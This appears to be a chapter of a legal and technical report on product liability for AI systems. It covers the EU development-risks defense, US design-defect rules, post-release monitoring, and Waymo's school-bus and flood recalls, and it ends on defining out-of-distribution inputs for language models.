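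A private settlement does not stop a public investigation. Uber settled over Herzberg's death before the end of March 2018, and the public knows how its software labeled her only because the NTSB continued its investigation.

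## Testing the defense that the defect could not have been discovered

An injured person who can't prove that a company was careless may still be able to prove that its product was defective. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded, because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but proposed the simpler rule that a manufacturer should pay whenever a defect in its product injures someone, because it can spread the cost among its customers and can do the most to reduce the danger. Most US states later adopted some form of this rule, known as strict product liability. The European Community did so in a 1985 directive, which member states had to write into their national laws.

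Traynor's reasons are weaker when nobody could have discovered the danger, because a manufacturer can't design around it and can hardly set a price for it. Governments also feared that liability for such dangers would discourage new medicines and machines. The 1985 directive therefore included the development-risks defense, though member states could leave it out. Critics pointed out that the directive was partly a response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, and that the drug's maker might have escaped liability under this defense. In a study for the European Commission, Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, described the defense's use in Europe as "still rather limited."

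### The old wording and the new

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date by one day. The old directive still governs earlier products, so courts will apply both for years. The 1985 wording below is as quoted in Litigation Letter, a newsletter for lawyers.

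| | 1985 directive, Article 7(e) | 2024 directive, Article 11(1)(e) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must prove about scientific and technical knowledge | That it was "not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered" | That its "objective state" was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered" |
| At what time | When the producer put the product into circulation | When the product reached the market or entered service, "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control" |

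The new directive expressly counts software as a product. It also covers a robotaxi that a company builds for its own fleet and never sells, because its first commercial use counts as putting it into service. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

### Whose knowledge counts

When the United Kingdom wrote the 1985 defense into its own law, it referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued because it thought this wording turned strict liability back into negligence. It lost in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, because the European Court of Justice found that the British wording could be read consistently with the directive. The court also explained the defense in its judgment.

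The standard of knowledge is objective. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* quotes the judgment, which counts the knowledge "of which the producer is presumed to have been informed", whatever the producer actually knew. That knowledge includes the most advanced research and isn't limited to the industry's usual practice. A robotaxi company therefore can't defend itself by showing that none of its competitors tested their cars in smoke. Avoiding tests doesn't help it under this rule either, because a court considers what someone could have discovered.

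The knowledge must also have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, said that an American study in an international English-language journal would count, but similar work published in Chinese by a researcher in Manchuria would not. Machine translation has made that example look dated, and most research on distribution shift is free to read online. This requirement now matters more for knowledge that companies keep private, such as a competitor's test results or the records behind a confidential settlement.

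Tesauro also thought that one scientist's warning could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if everyone else believed the product was safe. If courts took this literally, AI developers would rarely succeed with the defense, because there are published warnings about most kinds of AI failure. A warning should count only if it is specific enough that a specialist would know what to look for.

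The company has to prove all this. The injured person must first prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new directive makes that easier. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has required, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

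### Where the defense is available

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the new directive into national law, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so someone injured by a new product in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law for a while.

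Most governments that have published their plans are keeping the defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), in an August 2026 update, lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden as keeping it. Hungary limits the defense for medicines, and Germany excludes products of genetic engineering from it. Finland has never allowed the defense and does not plan to start.

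A state could still deny the defense to makers of driverless cars. The directive allows new restrictions only for specific categories of products, and the state must show that the restriction serves the public interest and is proportionate, notify the Commission, and wait up to six months for its opinion.

The United Kingdom has left the EU and still applies its own 1987 statute. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales is reviewing product liability law.

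### Infected blood and cracked bottles

The wording of the defense leaves open whether a company can use it if the company knew that some of its products were dangerous but could not tell which ones. Courts in Germany and England have ruled that the company cannot.

The German case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1995, concerned a reusable mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The bottler argued that it inspected its bottles with the best available technology and could not have found this crack. The court held that the defense covers only dangers that nobody could have known about, and everyone in the trade knew that reused glass bottles can crack. It made no difference that the bottler could not find the crack in this bottle. The court also limited the defense to design faults, and the crack was a fault in a single bottle.

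In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the Queen's Bench Division heard the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood services knew that some of their blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test for it. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He also rejected the defense because, as CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains, the risk was known, and it was irrelevant that the virus could not be detected in an individual bag. On his reading, a producer can use the defense only until accessible information reveals the problem.

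In 1999, a Dutch court heard the case of a heart patient who caught HIV from donated blood. The donor had been infected too recently for any test to detect the virus. The court agreed that the blood was defective but excused the supplier, even though specialists knew that such cases could occur. Burton considered this decision and did not follow it. His position fits the purpose of strict liability better, because a supplier that knows roughly how many bags will be infected can insure against the claims or include their cost in its price. It can't do that for a danger nobody has discovered.

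Two later English rulings on artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), departed from Burton's reasoning on another point. They allowed courts to consider whether a risk was avoidable when deciding whether a product is defective. That could help an AI developer argue that its product has no defect, but it doesn't widen the defense.

### Applying the blood case to an AI model

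The developer of a driving model is in a similar position to the blood services. It knows that the model will fail on some unfamiliar inputs, but not which ones, and it can often estimate how frequently. If a known risk rules out the defense even when nobody could find the infected bag, it should also do so when nobody could pick out the dangerous input. The developer arguably has a weaker case for the defense, because the blood services at first had no test for an infected bag, while simulating the right scene would usually expose the model's weakness.

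A developer's best reply is that each unknown weakness is a separate defect. The infected bags of blood all had the same defect, and specialists knew what it was. A driving model may have thousands of weaknesses with different causes, such as a shortcut in one case and missing data in another. Knowing that models sometimes fail is more like the knowledge doctors had in 1975 that blood can carry disease, which would not have let them discover HIV. Every maker of a complicated product knows that it may contain undiscovered flaws, so the defense would be useless if such general knowledge defeated it. Yet European lawmakers kept the defense when they extended the directive to software.

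The bottle case supports this reply, because the German court left the defense available for design defects. Most of the bottles had no crack, but the software's weakness is a design defect because every car with the same software has it.

How the injured person describes the defect therefore matters a great deal:

- **"The model fails on some unfamiliar inputs."** The developer certainly knew this, but it may not be a defect. The public could expect blood without hepatitis, but nobody can expect a car that never makes a mistake. The description works better if the model fails unusually often. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the European Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat each one as defective without proof that it is faulty.
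- **"The model misses people in heavy smoke."** This is very probably a defect, and specialists could have discovered it. The defense should fail.
- **"The model mistakes a new firefighting foam for empty road."** This is a defect too, but perhaps nobody could have discovered it before release.

The reply works against the first description but not the second, so the developer still has a defense for kinds of weakness that nobody had recognized.

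Even then, a court has to decide what "could be discovered" means. Anyone could have sprayed the foam in front of a car and watched what happened, or heated one of the furnace covers in *Doughty* above 500 degrees. Almost nothing is undiscoverable if every possible experiment counts, but if a court counts only experiments that a reasonable company would have paid for, the defense becomes a negligence test, which the 1997 judgment was meant to prevent. A court could sensibly take a middle position and ask whether accessible knowledge gave specialists a reason to run the experiment, whatever it would have cost. Under this test, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that it ran out of time before testing smoke, which was number 350 on a list of 400 conditions.

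### Updates and the relevant time

Under the 1985 directive, a producer was judged by the knowledge available when the product left its hands. German lawyers call this the factory-gate principle. In *Stellungnahme*, a statement to the German parliament, law professor Schmidt-Kessel says the central change in the new law is that it replaces this principle with one based on the manufacturer's control.

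A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates, even if it never sends any, so a car that can receive updates may stay within its maker's control for many years after the sale. If a university publishes a study of a weakness three years after the car went on sale, the maker may lose the defense for later accidents.

Courts will probably require the maker to show that the defect remained undiscoverable up to the accident, although the word "or" in the new defense leaves some doubt. A maker could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at one of the listed times, and choose the day of release. But that reading would make the reference to control almost pointless, and the directive's preamble also refers to knowledge during the period of control.

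Makers also have what *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) calls the "later defect defense", which excuses a company if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The new directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, if this is within the maker's control. The development-risks defense remains available in such cases. A company that sends out a faulty update can therefore still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault, but it can't avoid liability by arguing that the car was safe when it left the factory.

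When a court decides whether a product is defective, one of the circumstances it must consider is the product's ability to keep learning. This weakens the excuse in Matthias's example that the elevator had changed its own settings after delivery. Suppose the elevator learns to save time by closing its doors faster, and breaks a passenger's arm. People are entitled to expect an elevator that can't learn to do that. An engineer could also have foreseen that a system rewarded for speed might close its doors faster.

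Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update comes out later. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to hold back improvements.

### Design defects in the United States

US law has no single equivalent of the development-risks defense. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement divides defects into three types, and foresight matters for only two of them:

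| Type of defect | What the injured person must show | Does foreseeability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departed from its intended design | No, the maker is liable even if it took all possible care |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks | Yes |
| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks | Yes |

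The cracked bottle would be a manufacturing defect, so the German and American rules reach the same result. The blood case would usually end differently in the United States, because nearly all states exempt blood suppliers from strict liability. An error that a model learned in training normally counts as part of the design, as in *Benavides*, so the injured person usually has to address foreseeability. Some states use other tests, such as Florida's consumer-expectations test.

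Companies often argue that their product was "state of the art", but courts variously take the phrase to mean the industry's usual practice, the best feasible technology, or the limits of scientific knowledge. Only the last resembles the European defense. A maker that followed the industry's usual practice may still lose if a safer design was feasible. In some states, such as Arizona, a statute makes conformity with the state of the art a defense, while in others it is only evidence for the jury.

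New Jersey briefly had a stricter rule. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), its Supreme Court held that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers that nobody could have known about. The court reasoned that the companies could spread the cost and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth, the court limited *Beshada* to its facts. But it required the manufacturer to prove that information about the danger had not been available, which is close to the European position.

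US law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) describes a federal ruling on social media apps in which the judge compared each disputed feature with a physical product and let some design claims proceed. Sharkey argues that product liability can cope with systems that learn, and that lawsuits help regulators by revealing information about poorly understood risks. Courts therefore have a reason not to accept the defense until the company has disclosed its test records.

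### One crash under both systems

Suppose a company starts selling a driverless car in Germany and the United States in March 2027. In June, a fire department begins using a new foam, and nobody knows that it interferes with the car's laser sensor. A researcher reports the interference in a paper published in September. The company could update the software overnight but does not, and one of its cars drives through the foam and breaks a firefighter's leg.

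The outcome depends on when the crash happens and how the foam affects the sensor. The foam might leave a gap in the readings, which the software treats as empty road, or it might produce false readings that look exactly like those from an empty road.

| Crash | Germany | A US state that requires a reasonable alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| July, gap in the readings | The defense probably fails, because specialists could have discovered how the software treats gaps | The firefighter has a good case if he can show that slowing down at gaps was practical |
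| July, false readings | The defense has its best chance of success | He probably loses, because the risk was not foreseeable |
| November, false readings | The defense probably fails, because the finding was accessible while the company still controlled the software | His design claim probably fails, because courts usually judge a design by what was foreseeable at the time of sale |

In the first row, the firefighter doesn't need to prove that anyone knew about the foam. Mud, a broken sensor or a dark, unreflective surface can also leave gaps in the data, so treating a gap as empty road was a recognizable weakness from the start. He would describe the defect as "driving on without data", which is better than the company's "an unknown reaction to a new foam" because it identifies what the engineers should have changed.

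In the November crash, the German court would not ask whether anyone at the company had read the study, because the wording of the defense concerns only whether the defect was discoverable. The company might object that two months was too short to develop and test an update. That would be relevant in negligence, but not to this defense. The American firefighter would have to argue that the company had a duty to act on what became known after the sale.

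The two systems also divide the burden of proof differently. If the experts can't agree on whether anyone could have discovered the false readings by July, the German court should reject the defense, because the company has to prove it. In the American case, the firefighter usually has to prove that the risk was foreseeable, so the same uncertainty would count against him.

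## Monitoring, warning and updating after release

The American firefighter injured in November can still argue that the company should have acted on the September study of the foam. The company could have kept its cars away from fires while it wrote an update.

A crash, a complaint or an odd entry in a driving log can reveal a danger, as that study did. The first failure may have been impossible to predict, but once engineers work out why it happened, they can describe, reproduce and search for that kind of failure. If another car then fails in the same way, the company can't claim to be surprised.

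### Duties after the sale

Section 10 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability deals with dangers that come to light after a sale. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions hold:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
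2. It can identify the people who need the warning and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Section 10 of the Restatement, which not every state has adopted, can require a seller to warn about a product's risks after sale even if the product was not defective when it was sold. Warning owners is easier for a carmaker that can send a message to every dashboard than for a company that sells ladders for cash and may not know who owns them. The Restatement's commentary says that constantly monitoring products in use is usually too burdensome to require, except for drugs and medical devices. That made sense in 1998, but monitoring is far less burdensome for a robotaxi company, which already receives data from all its cars.

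Section 11, on recalls, is narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product, or for recalling it carelessly, only if the government specifically required the recall or the seller volunteered to do it. This gives sellers a reason not to volunteer. The rule matters less to a robotaxi company that keeps its own fleet, because ordinary negligence law applies each time the company sends the cars out again.

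German courts demand more, requiring manufacturers under general tort law to monitor their products after sale, including by checking accident reports and scientific journals as well as reading complaints. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to other companies' accessories, after a Honda motorcycle fitted with another maker's handlebar fairing crashed and its rider died. In a 2008 case about electrically adjustable care beds, the court held that a manufacturer doesn't always have to pay for repairs, since a warning may be enough to let owners avoid the danger. But a warning to a driverless car's owner does little to protect a firefighter kneeling in the road, so the maker would usually have to change the software or restrict its use.

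### What regulators must hear about

In the US, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that its product has a safety defect. It may make that determination long after the first failure.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash involving a driverless or Level 2 system if someone was killed or taken to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian or cyclist was struck. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, even an unconfirmed news story. When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school on January 23, 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28.

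The order covers only crashes, so a company need not report a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on industry. Near misses are much more common than crashes and could reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, but for now most records of them stay with the companies. NHTSA plans to turn the order, which expires in 2028, into a regulation.

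Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report injuries under other EU rules. Neither article applies directly to cars.

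The Act as passed in 2024 set both articles to start applying on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products that the EU already regulated, such as medical devices. The European Commission has proposed delaying the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for regulated products. The two articles would then have almost nothing to apply to until those rules took effect.

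### From a report to an update

A developer that receives a report of a failure can proceed in seven steps:

1. Collect similar reports from vehicle logs, customers, police, news stories and research.
2. Group them by cause.
3. Test whether a group is larger than chance would explain.
4. Restrict use where the failure could be dangerous.
5. Warn people who can protect themselves or others, such as owners, doctors or fire departments.
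6. Update the software.
7. Check that the failure has become rarer and that no other failure has become more common.

If a failure could kill someone, the developer should restrict use on the first day, before looking for the cause.

Grouping reports takes judgment, because reports of the same outcome may have different causes. Five cars that pass a stopped school bus may have five different faults, and an update that fixes one will leave the other four. Reports that look unrelated can also share a cause. A car that brakes for a plastic bag and another that brakes for steam may both be reacting to a sensor that registers lightweight, drifting material as solid.

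### Two reports a month, then seven

Suppose a company receives an average of two reports a month of cars braking hard for no visible reason, and one month it receives seven. If the reports are independent and the average rate is steady, the chance of exactly k reports in a month is e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1.

| Reports in a month | Chance |
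|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 1.2% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% |

Seven reports would therefore be a good reason to investigate. But a company that tracks 100 kinds of failure runs 1,200 of these tests a year, so it should expect about five false alarms.

The company should also count reports per mile, because its fleet may grow. If the fleet doubles, four reports a month become normal, and seven or more will occur by chance in 11% of months. The test is slow to detect modest changes. If the fleet stays the same size and the failure becomes twice as common, the count will reach seven in only 11% of months. Yearly totals detect such a change more reliably. The normal total is 24, and 38 or more would occur by chance in about 0.5% of years, but a doubled failure rate would produce that many in about 94% of years.

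### Failures that nobody reports

The count depends on people reporting what they see, and most don't. In a 2006 review of 37 studies on the side effects of medicines, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that typically about 94% of side effects went unreported. If that were also true of the braking cars, two reports a month would mean about 33 incidents a month. If a news story then prompted twice as many people to report, the failure rate would appear to double even if it hadn't changed.

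Some failures are almost invisible to the people who could report them. Epic, a US maker of hospital records software, sells a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Doctors notice false alarms because the alarms interrupt them, but when the model misses a patient no alert appears, and a doctor who later diagnoses sepsis may not think of the model.

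A hospital can find missed sepsis cases by checking the records of a random sample of patients without alerts. At Michigan, about 5.4% of stays without alerts involved sepsis, so a doctor reviewing 200 of those records would have found about eleven missed cases in a few days.

A model that works well at first can also get worse later. When Covid-19 arrived in spring 2020, the patient population at Michigan changed so much that the hospital switched the sepsis model off. A study of 24 US hospitals found that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around that time. Staff could hardly overlook that many alerts, but if the shift had made the model raise fewer alerts, they might have welcomed the change without suspecting a problem.

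Hospitals can easily track the daily share of patients with alerts, and can use a two-sample test to compare new patients' data with the training data. Measuring accuracy is harder because a useful alert can change the patient's outcome. If doctors give antibiotics early and the patient never develops full sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record. A developer who retrains the model on such records may teach it not to flag the kind of patients it was helping.

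### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains that a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the release, a car stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

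Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. The same month, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Atlanta, and on October 17 NHTSA opened an investigation. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded from one case that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in such events. On October 30 the company decided to send out an urgent fix, and it installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, dated September 25 to November 14, and no collisions. The first citation came three days after Waymo's monitoring recorded the problem, but the company did not yet understand what it had recorded.

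Twelve citations in 51 days is about one every four days. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of 13 days without a citation would have been just under 5%. Two weeks of school without a citation would therefore have been fair evidence that the update had helped, but not that it had eliminated the fault.

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Austin's school district told Waymo on November 20 that five violations had occurred since November 5, the date of a letter in which Waymo reported the fix. Some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

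Four days later, NHTSA followed up with an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), which cited 19 incidents and asked whether the company had paused service, had a fix, and would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5, after updating every car. The filing still mattered because it put the company's description of the fault and the remedy on the public record, where NHTSA could later check them against events.

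Waymo refused to suspend service around schools. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it pointed to a much lower rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. That rate is good evidence for the cars' safety in general but weak evidence about how they behave around school buses. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, accused the company of "clearly prioritizing operations over safety". The district's demand would have stopped the cars for more than eight hours a day, but Waymo could have considered smaller restrictions, such as avoiding known bus stops at pickup times.

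In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Even 100 perfect encounters that day would have shown only that the cars' failure rate in such a test was below about 3%, by the rule of three.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. One, on January 12, seems to have had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

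If that account holds up, the November update could have fixed the original fault without preventing this incident. Waymo's engineers could fairly point that out, but the children boarding the bus were in the same danger either way. A company testing an update should check whether the dangerous outcome still occurs, as well as whether the update removed the cause it targeted.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025 (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The published counts don't explain this, since Austin had documented 19 incidents by November 24, 2025 and only five more by mid-January. NHTSA may know of later incidents or ones elsewhere. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA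 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer vacation.

Austin could count the violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds. In a district without such cameras, perhaps no one but Waymo would have noticed the same fault.

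### Waymo and the flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept the car into a creek. Waymo had opened its service in the city less than two months earlier.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The fault may therefore lie in how the software responded to the water rather than in a failure to recognize it, as with the Nvidia model that planned paths into obstacles it had detected. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The detector also shows that the company had foreseen floods as a kind of hazard, though not this particular flood.

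Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years by then. A fleet that drove mostly in drier places would have had few chances to reveal it.

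The restrictions were an interim remedy. NHTSA's May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Nine days later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo was using those alerts to decide where its cars could go, so the restrictions could work only if an alert came before the road flooded.

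The company then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, in addition to San Antonio. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called the pause responsible but added that "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather." Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, after changing its weather alerts and improving how the software detects and steers around floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The improvement to detection suggests perception was at least part of the problem.

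A third recall left the same question open. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they give too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognize the zone.

Waymo reacted much faster to the flood than to the school buses. It restricted the fleet within hours of a single car ending up in a creek, but with the buses it let the cars continue while it prepared a fix. Nobody was hurt, but that doesn't show the decision was reasonable, since a child could have been crossing on any of those occasions, and a student was crossing in one of the Austin incidents.

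### When the update causes the failure

The school-bus fault shows how an update can break something. Waymo's software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses, and according to the recall report, the fault appeared only when Waymo changed a different part of the software. An engineer who tested each part separately might have found nothing wrong.

Retraining a model carries a similar risk, because two versions with nearly the same accuracy can disagree on many individual inputs. Suppose an update corrects 100 errors in a test set and introduces 40 new ones. The model is better on average, but it now fails on some inputs it used to handle correctly, and users may have come to trust it on inputs like those.

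Developers can reduce this danger by rerunning every scene in which an earlier version failed, along with a broad selection of scenes that it handled well. They can also install an update on a few cars first, which catches common faults but not rare ones. A fault that produces a citation every four days across the whole fleet would produce one about every 85 days if only 5% of the cars had the update.

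A correction can also overshoot. Waymo's feature had a purpose, since a car that never moves near a bus may block it. Similarly, the developer of a sepsis model can overcorrect for missed cases by lowering the alert threshold so far that doctors ignore the alerts.

Delaying an update also has drawbacks. If a developer tests a fix for six months, the known fault remains in use during that time, and the developer can lose a defense under the new EU directive if it has not provided a safety update. Restricting use in the meantime can give the developer time to test properly.

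### Whether a fix admits fault

A company may fear that fixing its product will look like an admission of fault. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an injured person from using a repair made after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Without this rule, a company would have a reason to leave a danger in place until the lawsuit was over. The injured person can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. State rules vary, and California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that its state's version does not apply to strict product liability.

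The federal rule doesn't protect the company from people injured after the repair. If the Atlanta flood had injured somebody in May, that person could have used the April restrictions to show that Waymo knew about the danger.

A recall is limited evidence that a particular product was defective, because recalls often cover many products that have nothing wrong with them. A carmaker can therefore argue that the plaintiff's car was not defective, but this argument is hard to make when the vehicles share software. In its filings on both school buses and floods, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The injured person would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

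A quick fix also proves little about whether the failure was foreseeable. Waymo began installing its school-bus update six days after deciding on it, but by then its engineers knew what to look for.

### The FTC's demand for incident records

NHTSA gets crash reports from carmakers automatically, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has had to demand similar records from AI companies. On September 30, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed AI security incidents. In October the FTC demanded documents about recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

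The FTC has subpoenaed evidence but has not shown that either company broke the law. Incident records could show when employees first learned of a kind of failure, what they did about it, and whether the company was telling customers something different at the time. An injured person who later sued would want the same records for the same reasons.

Such demands could also discourage employees from writing notes that a regulator might read, leaving engineers with less to learn from. Fixed reporting rules reduce this problem. A carmaker has to report a serious crash within five days whether or not anyone wrote a memo about it.

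## Applying the same steps to language models and agents

Language models have a less clearly defined purpose than cars. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose incident records the FTC has demanded, sell them for almost anything people can put into words. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public internet. They then train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, text written by other models, and practice tasks such as programming exercises. A company may then turn the model into what engineers call an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or access to a database, and letting it work through a task by acting, reading the result and choosing what to do next.

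Checking whether an input was unfamiliar is hardest for these systems, because the experts first have to agree on what to compare it with.

### What counts as the training distribution

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that each stage of training has its own distribution. A programming request in an unusual format may resemble much of the text from the first stage but none of the example answers from a later one. The model might then know how to solve the problem but fail to follow the instructions. An expert who calls an input out of distribution should therefore say which stage they mean.

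The most literal definition is the text the model was trained on. Outsiders usually can't see it, so they rely on substitutes. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted public code collections on GitHub and found 684,596 labeled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck (a language with only eight commands) and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. They then gave five models the same 80 programming problems in Python and in five rare languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the rare languages with any of the prompting methods tried. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) doesn't need a substitute because it trains a small model from scratch on stories without typos and then adds typos. Nobody can do that with a commercial model.

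Even full access to the training text would not settle the matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of the question or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. A search of the training text for an altered riddle would find many near-perfect matches, and those matches would probably be why the model failed.

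A second definition uses the probability that the model assigns to an input. This doesn't require the training text, but it leaves out the probability of the right answer, which McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found usually matters more in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to use a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet. When it encoded sentences, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. When it decoded them, its accuracy was 51% if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if it was not. An ordinary request can therefore be hard because the right answer is unlikely text.

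One could also define the distribution as a mix of tasks, such as translating letters or sorting lists, and ask how common a given task was in training. This fits the way people use these models, but there is no natural rule for how broadly to define a task. GPT-4 was much better at a cipher that shifts letters 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at one that shifts them 2 places, although both need the same procedure. Experts could disagree about whether the 2-place cipher is a rare task or part of a familiar one, "decoding a cipher."

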